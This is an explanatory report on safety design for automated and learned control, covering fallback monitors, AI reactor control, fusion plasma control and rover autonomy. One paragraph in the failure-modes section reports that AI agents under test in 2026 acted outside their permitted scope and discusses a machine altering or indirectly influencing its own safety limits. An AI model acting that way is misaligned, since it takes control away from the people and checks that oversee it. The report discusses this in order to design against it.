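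AIFS and the physics-based system are only partly independent. They calculate the following days in quite different ways, but AIFS starts from the physics-based system's analysis, so a bad analysis can spoil both forecasts. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes work towards running, in real time, a network that forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis. Such a network could provide a second fallback, though it would use many of the same observations. Because AI forecasts take little computing power, they may also make countries' forecasts less independent of each other, if services that used to run different models all adopt the same network.

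For now, the case for keeping physics-based forecasting is strong at a centre like ECMWF, which also needs it for starting data and training data, and weaker for a small service that could get a physics-based forecast from someone else. A centre can also save money without closing the model. In its May 2026 upgrade, for example, ECMWF (2026) stopped producing a separate single forecast that duplicated part of the ensemble, while improving how the physics-based system handles heavy local rain. Every few years, a service could review whether to keep its physics-based model by counting how often that model's forecast led to a better warning than the AI forecast alone would have.

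### Three ways the design fails

The monitor and the controller may share a sensor. If the test car's only distance sensor overstates the distance by 5 m, the monitor will switch when the car is actually 10 m from the wall. The car will travel 5 m before the brakes take effect, then hit the wall at about 7 m/s. Crenshaw notes that an early Simplex system for balancing a pole could not have prevented a fall caused by a faulty sensor. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) also points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller.

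The best remedy is to give the monitor its own sensor, preferably of a different type so that fog or dirt doesn't affect both sensors. Where that isn't possible, the monitor can treat doubtful data as a reason to stop. Crenshaw did this in a laboratory where a camera tracked model cars that had been colliding. New vision software gave a confidence estimate for each car's position, and the system stopped any car whose position was too uncertain. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds an uncertainty monitor to the usual limits, so the design can handle some physical failures as well as software ones.

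The fallback may also deteriorate from neglect, because it is rarely used when the main controller is good. Suppose wear reduces the test car's braking from 5 to 4 m/s². The car then needs 12.5 m to stop, but the monitor still switches at 15 m, which leaves only 10 m after the delay. The car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s, although the monitor and both controllers have worked as designed. Regular drills that deliberately switch to the fallback would reveal the weaker braking, but somebody also has to measure the result and update the limit. A physics-based weather model needs the same upkeep, and staff who still use its forecasts often enough to judge them.

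Finally, the machine may be able to alter its own limits. Sha requires proof that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller or the software that chooses between them. His sorting system keeps the two sorting programs in separate virtual machines, and he proposes putting the simple controller on its own chip, where faults in the main operating system can't affect it. In 2026, AI agents under test acted outside their permitted scope, so designers shouldn't assume that a capable machine will obey instructions not to change its limits.

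The machine should therefore have no permission to change the monitor, the limits or the logs, and two people should have to approve any change to them. The machine should also be prevented from influencing the limits indirectly, which it could do if a program recalculated them each month from data the machine produces, or if engineers widened them on the machine's advice.

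## Letting a learned controller adjust a reactor

Engineers can calculate how fast a reactor's power will rise after a control rod moves by a given amount, so they can limit the harm a learned controller can do even if they don't understand how it works. The size of the movement largely determines whether there are minutes or a fraction of a second to respond to a mistake.

### Why delayed neutrons leave time to respond

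In a reactor at steady power, each generation of neutrons is as large as the one before. If k is the size of one generation divided by the size of the last, the reactivity, ρ, measures how far the reactor is from that balance:

ρ = (k − 1)/k

The power rises when ρ is above zero and falls when it is below. Withdrawing a control rod adds reactivity.

In a typical water-cooled reactor, a neutron generation lasts about 0.0001 seconds. If every neutron appeared immediately after fission, a reactivity of 0.00065 would multiply the power by about 2.7 every 0.0001/0.00065 = 0.15 seconds. Engineers call this time the period, and no operator could keep up with one that short.

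Reactors are controllable because some of the neutrons are released late. With uranium-235 fuel, about 0.65% of them come from fragments of split atoms that decay seconds or minutes after the split. This share is called the delayed-neutron fraction, β, so β is about 0.0065. There are several kinds of fragment, but a simple model can give them all one decay constant, λ, of 0.08 per second, so that they decay after 12.5 seconds on average.

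While ρ is below β, the reactor needs the late neutrons to keep its power up. Each one starts a burst of fissions that dies out, leaving β/(β − ρ) new fragments behind. With ρ at 0.00065, that is 0.0065/0.00585, or 1.11 new fragments for each old one. Growth of 11% per 12.5 seconds gives a period of

T = (β − ρ)/(λ × ρ) = 0.00585/(0.08 × 0.00065) ≈ 112 seconds

Once ρ exceeds β, the chain reaction grows without waiting for the late neutrons. If Λ is the generation time and ρ exceeds β by 0.001, the period is

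T = Λ/(ρ − β) = 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1 seconds

| | Small addition | Large addition |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity added | 0.00065 | 0.0075 |
| Period | 112 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Time for the power to double, once the rise has settled | 78 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| Growth during one second's delay | Under 1% | About 22,000-fold, if nothing else stopped it |

The large addition is less than 12 times the small one, but the power rises over 1,000 times faster.

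Even the small addition makes the power jump by about 11% in the first fraction of a second, then rise slowly. If the protection system is set to 120% of the starting power, it will shut the reactor down after about nine seconds. Without a shutdown, the power would double after a little over a minute, so a person would have time to notice the rise and put the rod back.

### Limiting what the controlled rod can add

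If a learned controller can move only one rod, and the rod's full travel adds no more than 0.00065 to reactivity, no command to that rod can produce a period much shorter than 112 seconds from steady power. This holds whether the command comes from poor training, a corrupted message or an attacker. Engineers can check the limit by measuring the rod's worth, its total effect on reactivity. For this one hazard, the measurement is stronger evidence than any practical number of failure-free trials.

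The same limit also protects against dangerous actions by human operators. In January 1961, at a small US Army reactor in Idaho called SL-1, someone lifted the central control rod much too far by hand during maintenance. That rod alone could raise the reactor's reactivity well past β. The power surge lasted a few thousandths of a second, and all three men on duty died.

The limit has to allow for other sources of reactivity. If an operator is already raising the power with another rod, the reactivity from that rod adds to the controller's. In many water-cooled reactors, colder water entering the core also adds reactivity. β falls as plutonium builds up in the fuel, because the fraction of neutrons that are delayed is about a third as large for plutonium-239 as for uranium-235. A cautious designer would therefore set the limit for the worst combination of these conditions over the life of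 the fuel.

Even a slow rise in power needs to be stopped. With a period of 112 seconds, power would increase more than 200 times in ten minutes if nothing intervened. In most reactors, hotter fuel reduces reactivity, which slows the rise and may end it. The protection system should shut the reactor down in any case.

The largest omission is heat removal. Fuel overheats when it produces heat faster than the coolant carries it away, which can happen even when every rod is in the right place. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut down within seconds, but the core later partly melted because it lost cooling. A controller that can also slow a pump or close a valve therefore needs a separate limit on each of those actions, because a limit on one rod does not restrict them.

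### The PUR-1 experiment

PUR-1, Purdue University's research reactor, dates from 1962, and Purdue converted it to digital control in 2019. It is the only facility the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed with a fully digital safety and control system, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Purdue’s research reactor aids in advanced reactor development* (2025). *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the reactor as having three control rods and a core cooled by the natural circulation of water, without pumps.

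The experiment that Idaho National Laboratory (INL) announced in July 2026 used a real-time link between the reactor in Indiana, high-performance computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. The team calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod and sent them through DeepLynx, INL's data and control platform.

The team first used a digital control loop, a program that adjusts the reactor's power automatically. It then made the loop more autonomous with a reinforcement-learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The task was to even out small fluctuations in power, and nobody at Purdue moved a rod by hand to do it. The reactor's own safety system could override the controller throughout.

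INL calls this a first, while *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) limits the claim to the United States.

Using an auxiliary rod is consistent with limiting how much reactivity the controller can add, but INL's announcement doesn't give the rod's worth, so an outsider can't calculate the worst case. It also doesn't give the running time or compare the learned controller's errors with those of the ordinary loop. The experiment is good evidence that a learned controller can work as part of a real reactor's control loop over a long-distance link, but it is still unknown whether learning improved the control.

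Remote control was feasible partly because the reactor's power changed slowly. With a period of 112 seconds, the power would drift by less than 1% during a one-second delay in the link. A lost connection is a bigger problem. El-Genk and Schriener (2026), in *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture*, say that a remote reactor must be able to operate safely by itself if somebody cuts or blocks its link to the operator.

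PUR-1 produces only about 10 kW of heat, roughly 1/300,000 as much as a large power reactor. That makes it a safe place for a first test, but it leaves several questions open:

- The fuel barely warms up, so the controller gets little experience of how temperature changes reactivity.
- Just after a shutdown, the fuel gives off several hundred watts, less than many toasters, so the test says almost nothing about cooling a larger core.
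- Xenon, a product of fission that absorbs neutrons, builds up over hours at high power and complicates control. At 10 kW there is very little of it.
- No turbine or electricity grid demands sudden changes in power.

PUR-1 has real sensor noise, rod drive behavior and network delays, all of which a simulator can model inaccurately. Littlechild (2026) reports in *The US' First Digital Nuclear Reactor Is Carrying Out 'First-Of-A-Kind Experiments'* that Purdue eventually wants to reduce costs by having operators monitor several reactors at once from remote control rooms.

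Purdue is also developing a more elaborate "semi-autonomous" design, which Chatzidakis (2026) outlines. One program identifies what the reactor is doing, such as starting up or running at constant power. Fixed rules then narrow the list of possible actions, and a neural network forecasts the result of each. A scoring system discards any action forecast to break a safety limit and picks the best of the rest. The fixed rules don't depend on the network's forecasts, but the safety-limit check does, so a dangerous action could pass if the network wrongly forecast that it was safe. The design would still need an independent monitor like the one in the Simplex architecture.

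### What simulations have found

A learned controller has to compete with a cheap and familiar method. Many plants use PID control, which works from the error, the gap between the target power and the measured power:

command = a × error + b × accumulated error + c × rate of change of error

Engineers choose the numbers a, b and c, and can follow every step of the calculation. The first term corrects the present error, the second removes persistent error, and the third damps sudden changes.

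Researchers at the University of Michigan tested reinforcement learning on a simulated microreactor, a reactor small enough to be built in a factory and carried by truck. Many microreactor designs use drums around the core instead of rods. Each drum absorbs neutrons on one side, so turning it changes the reactivity. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when the team added random noise to the power measurements, the learned controllers made smaller errors than PID with less control effort. Several learning programs working together could also move the drums independently while keeping the core balanced, which a single program could not learn to do. The team had yet to test the controllers in more detailed simulations or on real equipment.

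INL's ACORN (Autonomous Control for Reactor Technologies) project got less favourable results in a model of PUR-1. ACORN uses predictive control, in which a program forecasts the results of possible actions, carries out the best one and repeats the process. *Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (Agarwal, 2025) compared PID with two predictive controllers, one that made its forecasts with short equations fitted to data and one that used a neural network. The table gives the mean squared error in ten-thousandths, and lower is better.

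| Time between actions | PID | Predictive, short equations | Predictive, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.33 | 1.08 | 6.12 |
| 5 seconds | 0.52 | 1.20 | 20,907 |
| 10 seconds | 4.80 | 1.44 | 12.81 |
| 20 seconds | 9.76 | 6.37 | 9.48 |

PID performed best when the controller acted often, and the short equations did when it acted less often. The neural network did worse than the short equations at every interval, and at five seconds its error was about 40,000 times PID's. In the slides, Agarwal calls the network's performance comparable, which is fair at 20 seconds but not at five.

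The PID controller, which acted every second, moved the rod 177 times, while the controller with short equations moved it 18 times. An operator worried about wear on the rod drive might accept the second controller's larger error.

The University of New Mexico's tests show that accurate predictions don't guarantee good control. El-Genk and Schriener worked with a simulated sodium-cooled microreactor called VSLLIM, designed to produce 1 to 10 MW of heat. Earlier in the project, the team had trained networks by supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce correct answers from examples. These networks predicted very accurately but performed poorly when controlling the simulated reactor in real time, and the team dropped them.

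A likely reason is that a controller's errors change its next input. If it places a rod slightly wrong, the reactor moves to a state that the training examples may not contain, and the next adjustment may be worse. The same problem arose when AIFS first had to forecast from its own output.

The New Mexico team then used reinforcement learning to train networks connected to the simulated reactor, so the training included the effects of the networks' own mistakes. During startups, the new controller placed the rods within 0.7% of their target positions. The report mainly compares its performance with that of a conventional controller doing the same startup, so the result is better evidence that a network can match a good method than that it can improve on one. Students at Purdue also ran a startup over an encrypted link, but the reactor in New Mexico was a simulation.

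VSLLIM would use fast neutrons, and in such reactors a neutron generation usually lasts less than a millionth of a second. The formula for a small addition of reactivity doesn't include the generation time, so a tightly limited rod would still leave minutes to respond. If the addition exceeded β, the power would rise far faster than in a water-cooled reactor, which makes the limit even more important.

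A learned program can work with the conventional controller. Rigby, Wagner and colleagues (2026) keep the PID controller and add a learned signal to its output for difficult changes in power. Engineers could limit the size of that signal and, if the network failed, switch it off and leave the PID controller running. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) instead uses learning at a supervisory level, for operating decisions and maintenance schedules. Either arrangement seems a better first step than letting a network control the rods alone.

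### Plans that go further than the evidence

ACORN's simulations are further along than its hardware tests. Agarwal (2026) reports in *An Overview on Autonomous COntrol for Reactor TechNologies (ACORN)* that by March 2026 the team had moved PUR-1's auxiliary rod remotely and set up two-way communication. Proposed tests on the reactor include a drifting sensor, false data from an attacker, a blocked connection and an unexpected change in reactivity. These would reveal much more than another steady run because they test what happens when the controller's information is wrong.

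PROMETHEUS is a much larger INL plan for a reactor that AI systems would design, analyse, manufacture and operate "with minimal human intervention". INL's director, John Wagner, told Congress in January 2026 that it could speed up schedules as much as fivefold and save billions of dollars, according to POWER Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on ‘PROMETHEUS’ AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*. These forecasts come from the organisation that wants to build the reactor. PROMETHEUS would draw data from two INL reactors, but one of them, the MARVEL microreactor, had not yet started up. In November, INL expected MARVEL to reach criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) in December, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026).

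| Project | What the controller has acted on | What to ask for next |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan drum control | A simulated reactor | A detailed simulator that another team built |
| New Mexico's VSLLIM | A simulated reactor, through an industrial-style controller | Faults and conditions outside the training runs |
| ACORN | Simulated reactors, with some remote rod movements at PUR-1 | Results of the proposed fault and cyberattack tests |
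| PUR-1, July 2026 | A real reactor at very low power | The rod's worth, hours run and a comparison with the ordinary loop |
| PROMETHEUS | Nothing yet | A design, with limits and a fallback |

### Keeping protection separate from control

General Design Criterion 24 in the US licensing rules requires designers to separate a reactor's protection system from its control systems. The systems may share parts, but if a shared part fails or is taken out of service, the remaining protection system must still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. Designers must also limit connections between the systems so that they don't significantly reduce safety.

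Suppose a reactor has three power sensors and shuts down when any two read above the limit. The controller also uses sensor A. If A sticks at a low reading, the controller will respond as if the power had dropped and withdraw a rod, which raises the power. The same fault weakens the protection against high power, because A can no longer help trigger a shutdown, so B and C must both work. With a fourth sensor, three good ones would remain, and any two of them could still shut the reactor down if the third failed.

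The criteria apply to water-cooled power plants, so for a research reactor like PUR-1 the principle matters more than the wording.

A learned controller can be connected to the reactor's protection system in less obvious ways. If engineers use one digital twin both to train the controller and to choose the shutdown limits, an error in the twin will affect both. A digital protection system might also run on the same kind of processor as the controller, or take updates from the same supplier. A design reviewer should ask for a list of everything the two systems share, including software and data. A link that can physically carry data in only one direction would let the controller read the protection system's measurements without being able to change that system.

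A bad controller is unacceptable even when the protection system is separate from it, because each time the controller pushes the power past a limit, the protection system has to shut the reactor down and could fail. The owner also loses electricity output with each shutdown.

### US licensing, remote operation and AI in November 2026

The NRC is rewriting much of its rulebook under a presidential order of May 2025. On 25 March 2026 it approved Part 53, a set of rules open to all types of reactor. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that Part 53 gives a central role to probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of failures would cause harm. An applicant with a learned controller would need to include the controller's failure rate in that assessment. Because testing supports only modest claims about reliability, a sensible applicant would assume that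 the controller fails often and show that the protection and cooling systems can cope.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may adopt separate rules for microreactors, known as Part 57. Under Part 57, it expects to issue an operating licence within 6 to 12 months of accepting an application, provided the applicant supplies everything it needs (*Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, 2026). To qualify, a reactor must contain no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium, and an accident must not expose anyone at the site boundary to more than 1 rem of radiation, roughly the dose from an abdominal CT scan (National Law Review, *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*).

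Devanney, who criticises other parts of the proposal, writes in *Part 57* that the draft doesn't prohibit remote operation and that a plant could in principle have nobody on site if the NRC agreed. The draft also has a category for "operator independent" plants, which keep the public dose below the limit without any action by an operator. Staff could run such a plant after completing the company's own training programme. One licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet, according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57*.

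Part 57 thus limits the consequences of a failure, much as a small rod worth does. This is sensible for a controller whose reliability nobody can prove, but the accident analysis must cover the worst thing the controller could do, including under an attacker's control. If a fleet of 50 reactors uses the same network, one bad software update could cause trouble at all of them at once, and the single operator could face 50 alarms even if each reactor stayed within the dose limit.

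These provisions may change. The NRC specifically asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, and the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* argues that whether the rule works will depend partly on the assumptions behind both. The presidential order required a final rule by 23 November 2026, but the NRC does not appear to have published one by then.

Another route starts with the Department of Energy (DOE), which can authorise test reactors without an NRC licence. Freedom Bunker counts seven new microreactor designs that reached criticality in 2026, mostly under DOE programmes, but these were physics tests, not sustained power production. News reports can also overstate progress. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC considers DOE- and Pentagon-authorized reactor pathway* (2026) said in July that the company Radiant was testing its reactor at full power, but in November Radiant said it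 was still in the review that comes before loading fuel.

A new NRC rule lets companies reuse evidence from DOE and military test reactors when they apply for a commercial licence. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, fear that the rule could weaken independent review, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. The NRC says that it will still review each application independently and that its safety requirements haven't changed. But one of its commissioners told Congress in May that the agency has lost many of its most experienced staff. Guidance on using the new route took effect on 23 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). A company should not expect a successful reactor test to count as a test of its learned controller unless that controller was running the reactor during the test.

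The NRC's independent safety advisers may also have a narrower role from February 2027. They would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), and a neural network in charge of control rods ought to count as one.

Guidance on AI is less developed than the rules on remote operation. In 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published considerations for using AI in nuclear applications, but these are advice, not licensing requirements. "Autonomous operation" in the Part 57 debate also covers conventional automatic control, so permission to run a reactor remotely wouldn't settle whether a neural network may control it.

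In early responses to ACORN's survey of reactor developers, suppliers and researchers, the regulatory path ranked as the biggest challenge for automated operation, ahead of cybersecurity, and the technical limits of software ranked last. Only 21% of the final 47 responses called AI necessary for autonomy. A company that can adjust its reactor with PID or short equations will probably find it much easier to make its case to a regulator.

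### Learned control of fusion plasmas

Fusion researchers have gone further with learned control on real machines. Their most common machine, the tokamak, holds plasma in a ring-shaped chamber. In 2022, Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a network trained in simulation had controlled the plasma in TCV, a Swiss tokamak. The network adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second and held the plasma in several shapes.

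In 2024, a team led from Princeton used machine learning to avoid tearing instabilities at DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. In these instabilities, magnetic field lines break and rejoin in a new pattern, which lets heat escape and can end the plasma. A neural network estimated the risk of an instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead. A controller trained by reinforcement learning then adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape to keep the pressure high and the estimated risk below a limit.

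Princeton researchers have since built PACMAN, a more general framework in which people set the goals. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) reports that it worked in five different experiments on a real machine. PACMAN made a decision every 20 milliseconds and controlled six heating systems at once, according to Chip.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja przejęła kontrolę nad plazmą. Ludzkość może spać spokojnie* (2026). In one experiment, it detected a tearing instability about 200 milliseconds ahead, enough time for about ten decisions.

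Next Step Fusion, a company in Luxembourg, has also used reinforcement learning to control magnetic coils at DIII-D from raw sensor readings. NS Energy's *AI Brings Smarter Control to Fusion* relies on the company's own account of the results. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) applies the method to a narrower task, keeping the plasma at the right height.

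Researchers can take these risks because a control failure mainly threatens the machine. A fusion plasma contains a few grams of fuel at most and cannot undergo a runaway chain reaction. If the controller makes a bad mistake, the plasma cools and the reaction stops. This sudden collapse, called a disruption, can still overheat the walls and put large forces on the structure. Future power plants will also contain radioactive tritium and metal that neutrons have made radioactive, so some risk to the public will remain.

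Today's experiments run in short pulses, often many in a day, so a failed pulse usually does little harm and provides data. Larger tokamaks store much more energy in the plasma, and a single disruption could cause expensive damage and a long shutdown. Their operators will be far less able to let a controller learn from its failures, and will have to rely more on simulation and on evidence from smaller machines.

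## Letting a spacecraft or rover decide for itself

A spacecraft's engineers may not learn of a mistake until long after it has done damage, and they can help only by radio. When a controller spoils a fusion pulse, by contrast, engineers in the same building can change the controller before the next pulse.

### Which decisions light delay leaves to the machine

People on Earth can correct a mistake only if it takes longer to do harm than the sum of four delays:

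signal to Earth + wait for a radio link + time to decide + signal back

In December 2025, commands to Perseverance travelled about 362 million km, according to Anthropic. Light takes 20 minutes to cover that distance, so a warning from the rover and an immediate reply would have taken 40 minutes. When the rover steers itself, it averages about 93 m an hour, and its software looks up to 15 m ahead. It would reach a rock 15 m away in about 10 minutes, half an hour before a command to stop could arrive.

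Nobody watches a Mars rover live, because orbiters relay its data only at certain times of day. Someone watching live could perhaps stop the rover in time when Mars is closest, since a signal's round trip then takes only about six minutes. Radio links can matter more than distance. The Moon is little more than a light-second away, yet the *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025) concludes that people on Earth could not drive Endurance, a proposed lunar rover, fast enough. It would have to cover 2,000 km in about four years, at roughly 1 km an hour, with few relay satellites.

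| Decision | Time before a mistake does harm | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| When to release a parachute or fire landing engines | Seconds or less | The lander |
| How to steer around a rock | About 10 minutes at Perseverance's speed | The rover, within areas set on Earth |
| What to do first about a fault in cruise | Seconds to hours | The spacecraft, which then waits for people |
| Where the next drive should go | Hours | People, with AI drafting two routes in December 2025 |
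| Which rock to sample | Days or more | Scientists |

### Remote Agent and the fault that stopped it

Spacecraft normally follow a list of commands, each set to run at a particular time. In May 1999, NASA tested a program called Remote Agent on the Deep Space 1 probe. Engineers gave it a set of goals, and it worked out the commands itself. One part planned a schedule, a second carried it out, and a third compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to identify what had broken.

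The team tested Remote Agent with simulated faults. It restarted an electronics unit that had stopped responding, recognised that a sensor was giving false readings, and responded to a thruster that was stuck shut by switching to a way of steering that didn't need that thruster.

On the second day, the ion engine kept running past the time when the plan called for it to stop. Two parts of the program that ran in parallel had become stuck, each waiting for the other. The fault worked like this:

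1. The first part checks whether an event has happened and finds that it hasn't.
2. Before the first part can go to sleep, the second part announces the event.
3. The first part goes to sleep until the next announcement, which never comes.

The gap between the check and the sleep was tiny, and ground tests had not triggered the fault. Tests are bad at finding such faults because events can happen in so many orders. Two programs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

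A model checker can go through every order in which a program's steps might run, at least in a simplified description of the program. Klaus Havelund and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center had done this for one module of Remote Agent about two years before the flight. They found five timing errors, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. The error that appeared in flight had the same form as one of those five, but it was in a neighbouring module that the researchers hadn't checked. After the flight, a second group using the same kind of tool found it quickly.

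The early check had therefore identified the right kind of mistake, and someone could have searched the rest of the code for it. That would have been laborious, because people had to translate the program by hand into a language that the checker could read. Still, finding a fault in one part of a system is a good reason to look for the same kind of fault in the rest. On 21 May the team ran a shorter version of the experiment, which met its remaining objectives.

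### Why safe mode works in cruise

The stuck program did little harm because Deep Space 1 was cruising through empty space, and controllers could turn Remote Agent off and go back to the ordinary software. In cruise, a spacecraft can usually protect itself by entering safe mode and waiting for instructions, and its software doesn't need to diagnose the fault first.

A spacecraft in safe mode can safely wait for instructions because there is almost nothing to hit and gravity determines most of its path. A few idle days won't change that path much. On 4 July 2015, ten days before the New Horizons probe was due to pass Pluto, two demanding tasks ran at once and overloaded its main computer. The probe switched to its backup computer and entered safe mode. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, but the team had it ready for science again within three days. It missed some low-priority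 observations.

If the spacecraft had paused in safe mode during the flyby, it would have missed the mission's one chance to see Pluto up close. For those days, the team changed the software so that after a fault it would try to recover and rejoin its schedule without waiting for Earth. Mission teams should therefore define the conditions in which safe mode applies and have a different response ready for any period when waiting is dangerous.

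### Choosing targets and rearranging the day

A program called AEGIS lets a rover at a new location measure a particular rock without waiting for scientists to look at its photographs. The program finds rocks in an image, compares features such as their size, shape and brightness with what scientists have asked for, and points an instrument at the best match. On Curiosity, an older Mars rover, that instrument is usually ChemCam, which vaporises a tiny spot with a laser and analyses the light.

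AEGIS's developers reported in 2017 that it had picked the most wanted type of material more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% for aiming without it. This is a good result, but it measures how well AEGIS matched a preference that people had already stated. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that AEGIS chooses neither the mission's objectives nor the geological explanation. The same is true of PIXL, an X-ray instrument on Perseverance that automatically takes longer measurements of spots whose chemistry looks interesting. Those measurements give no information about the spots it passed over. AEGIS may skip a strange new rock that doesn't match the scientists' request, so it would make sense to use a few measurements on rocks picked at random.

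Perseverance also rearranges its own schedule. Until October 2023, people fixed the start times of its activities in advance. If planners allowed an hour for a job that took 40 minutes, the rover could sit idle for the other 20. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes the On Board Planner, which adjusts the schedule to current conditions and to how long each activity actually takes. The energy it saves on jobs such as heating can go to more science or longer drives. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner raised scientific productivity by more than 10%. Scheduling is a good job to delegate early because a poor schedule will usually only lose an observation or waste some energy.

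### How Perseverance finds its way

Perseverance's self-driving system, AutoNav, chooses paths with a component called ENav. The rover builds a height map from pairs of photographs taken from slightly different positions. ENav ranks possible paths towards the next waypoint with a quick estimate, then checks the most promising ones in detail, wheel by wheel, with a margin for slipping. The rover follows a safe path for a short distance while the process repeats. *MLNav* (2022) reports that in the final commissioning test in 2021, engineers deliberately set the goal behind a rock, and ENav found a way around it.

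*MLNav* proposes using a neural network to rank the paths while leaving the detailed check unchanged. If the network ranks the paths badly, the rover wastes time, but it still won't take a path that fails the check.

JPL says that the rover has driven over 90% of its distance autonomously. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, repeat that figure but also give a breakdown up to 11 December 2025 that is less flattering:

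| Driving mode | What the rover may do | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Choose its own path around hazards | 31.9 km | 75% |
| Guarded | Assess the ground and stop for an obstacle | 0.3 km | Under 1% |
| Unguarded | Follow the path from Earth | 9.9 km | 23% |

The higher figure probably includes ground that the software assessed without being free to change the route. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, wrote that AutoNav had been used to "evaluate" 88% of the distance in the first Martian year. In The Straits Times' *NASA’s Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars*, however, project manager Steven Lee says 90% of drives were done "with no human intervention". The 75% figure is the better measure of how much steering the rover has taken over. It is still far more than for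 Spirit and Opportunity, which used an earlier AutoNav for about 5% of their distance, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*.

Even in the first mode, people choose the destination, mark areas that the rover must stay out of, and limit the terrain it may cross. At first ENav could not send the rover up slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on how badly a test rover had performed in pure sand. The limit caused no trouble on the crater floor, but for two months in 2024 the rover could not use AutoNav because the ground was too steep or too rocky.

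Engineers raised the limits after running many simulated drives, and new software reached the rover in August 2025. By then they had removed some wheel motors from the full-size test rover on Earth for durability tests, so they couldn't finish testing every new driving feature. They sent the software with the untested features switched off. This seems a sensible way to meet a deadline, provided the features stay off until they are tested.

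### Hazards that the height map misses

A height map shows rocks and slopes but gives much less information about what the ground is made of. JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel* explains that Curiosity's AutoNav did not avoid the small, sharp rocks that punched holes in the rover's wheels. In autumn 2024, Perseverance's planners sent it up a hill that looked easy and resembled ground that both rovers had crossed before. The soil was so loose that many drives stopped early, and the team had to find another way up. Keeping a human planner therefore does not fully protect a rover from misjudged terrain.

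*Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) proposes a neural network that estimates from images how easily a rover could cross the ground. The researchers would keep the existing geometric checks alongside it, which is wise because there is little Martian driving data to train it on.

Perseverance also has to measure how far it has moved. Counting wheel turns is unreliable when the wheels slip, so the rover tracks features from one photograph to the next, a technique called visual odometry. This has succeeded 99.83% of the time. But 34 failures, 42% of the mission's total, happened on one 75 m stretch of ground that had hardly any visible features and made up less than 0.2% of the distance driven.

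The first two drives on this ground stopped automatically, which gave people time to think. The ground had proved firm, and they knew the rover could free itself even after spinning its wheels for 20 m without getting anywhere. For the third drive, they turned off the automatic response that had stopped the earlier drives and required one successful position check every 20 m, and the rover got across.

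NASA's Ingenuity helicopter had a similar problem in January 2024, but it was in the air and had to land, whereas a rover can stop when its data are doubtful. Ingenuity also navigated by tracking features on the ground, and investigators concluded that the sand ripples below it most likely had too few features to track. It hit the ground at speed, damaged its rotor blades and never flew again.

Small errors in position also add up over a long drive. Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* reports that this limited the longest autonomous drive to about 700 m over three days. In February 2026, Perseverance began correcting its position by matching its photographs to a map made from orbit. The calculation runs on a fast commercial processor whose memory has become faulty, so the rover repeats it and accepts the answer only if two runs agree, normally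 to within 10 cm. Maimone and colleagues report that the first attempt failed and the next two matched. Repeating the calculation catches random memory errors but would not catch an error in the map, because every run uses the same map.

### The drives of 8 and 10 December 2025

AutoNav needs waypoints to drive towards, and people had always drawn them. According to JPL (2025), the idea of having generative AI draw them came after a small JPL team spent three weeks trying such tools on several rover operations tasks.

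The engineers gave data and advice from years of rover driving to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. For each drive, Claude then received high-resolution images from the HiRISE camera on a Mars orbiter, along with data on the slope of the ground. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and built a route from ten-metre segments. It criticised and revised its draft, then wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, the format the rover's human planners use.

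Engineers checked the commands in the digital twin that JPL uses every day, then made what Anthropic calls minor changes, such as splitting the route into shorter segments where it passed between sand ripples. Perseverance drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours.

In its announcement, JPL said the route was made "without the input of human route planners". That description fits the AI's draft better than the route the rover received, and even the draft relied on what planners had learned over the years.

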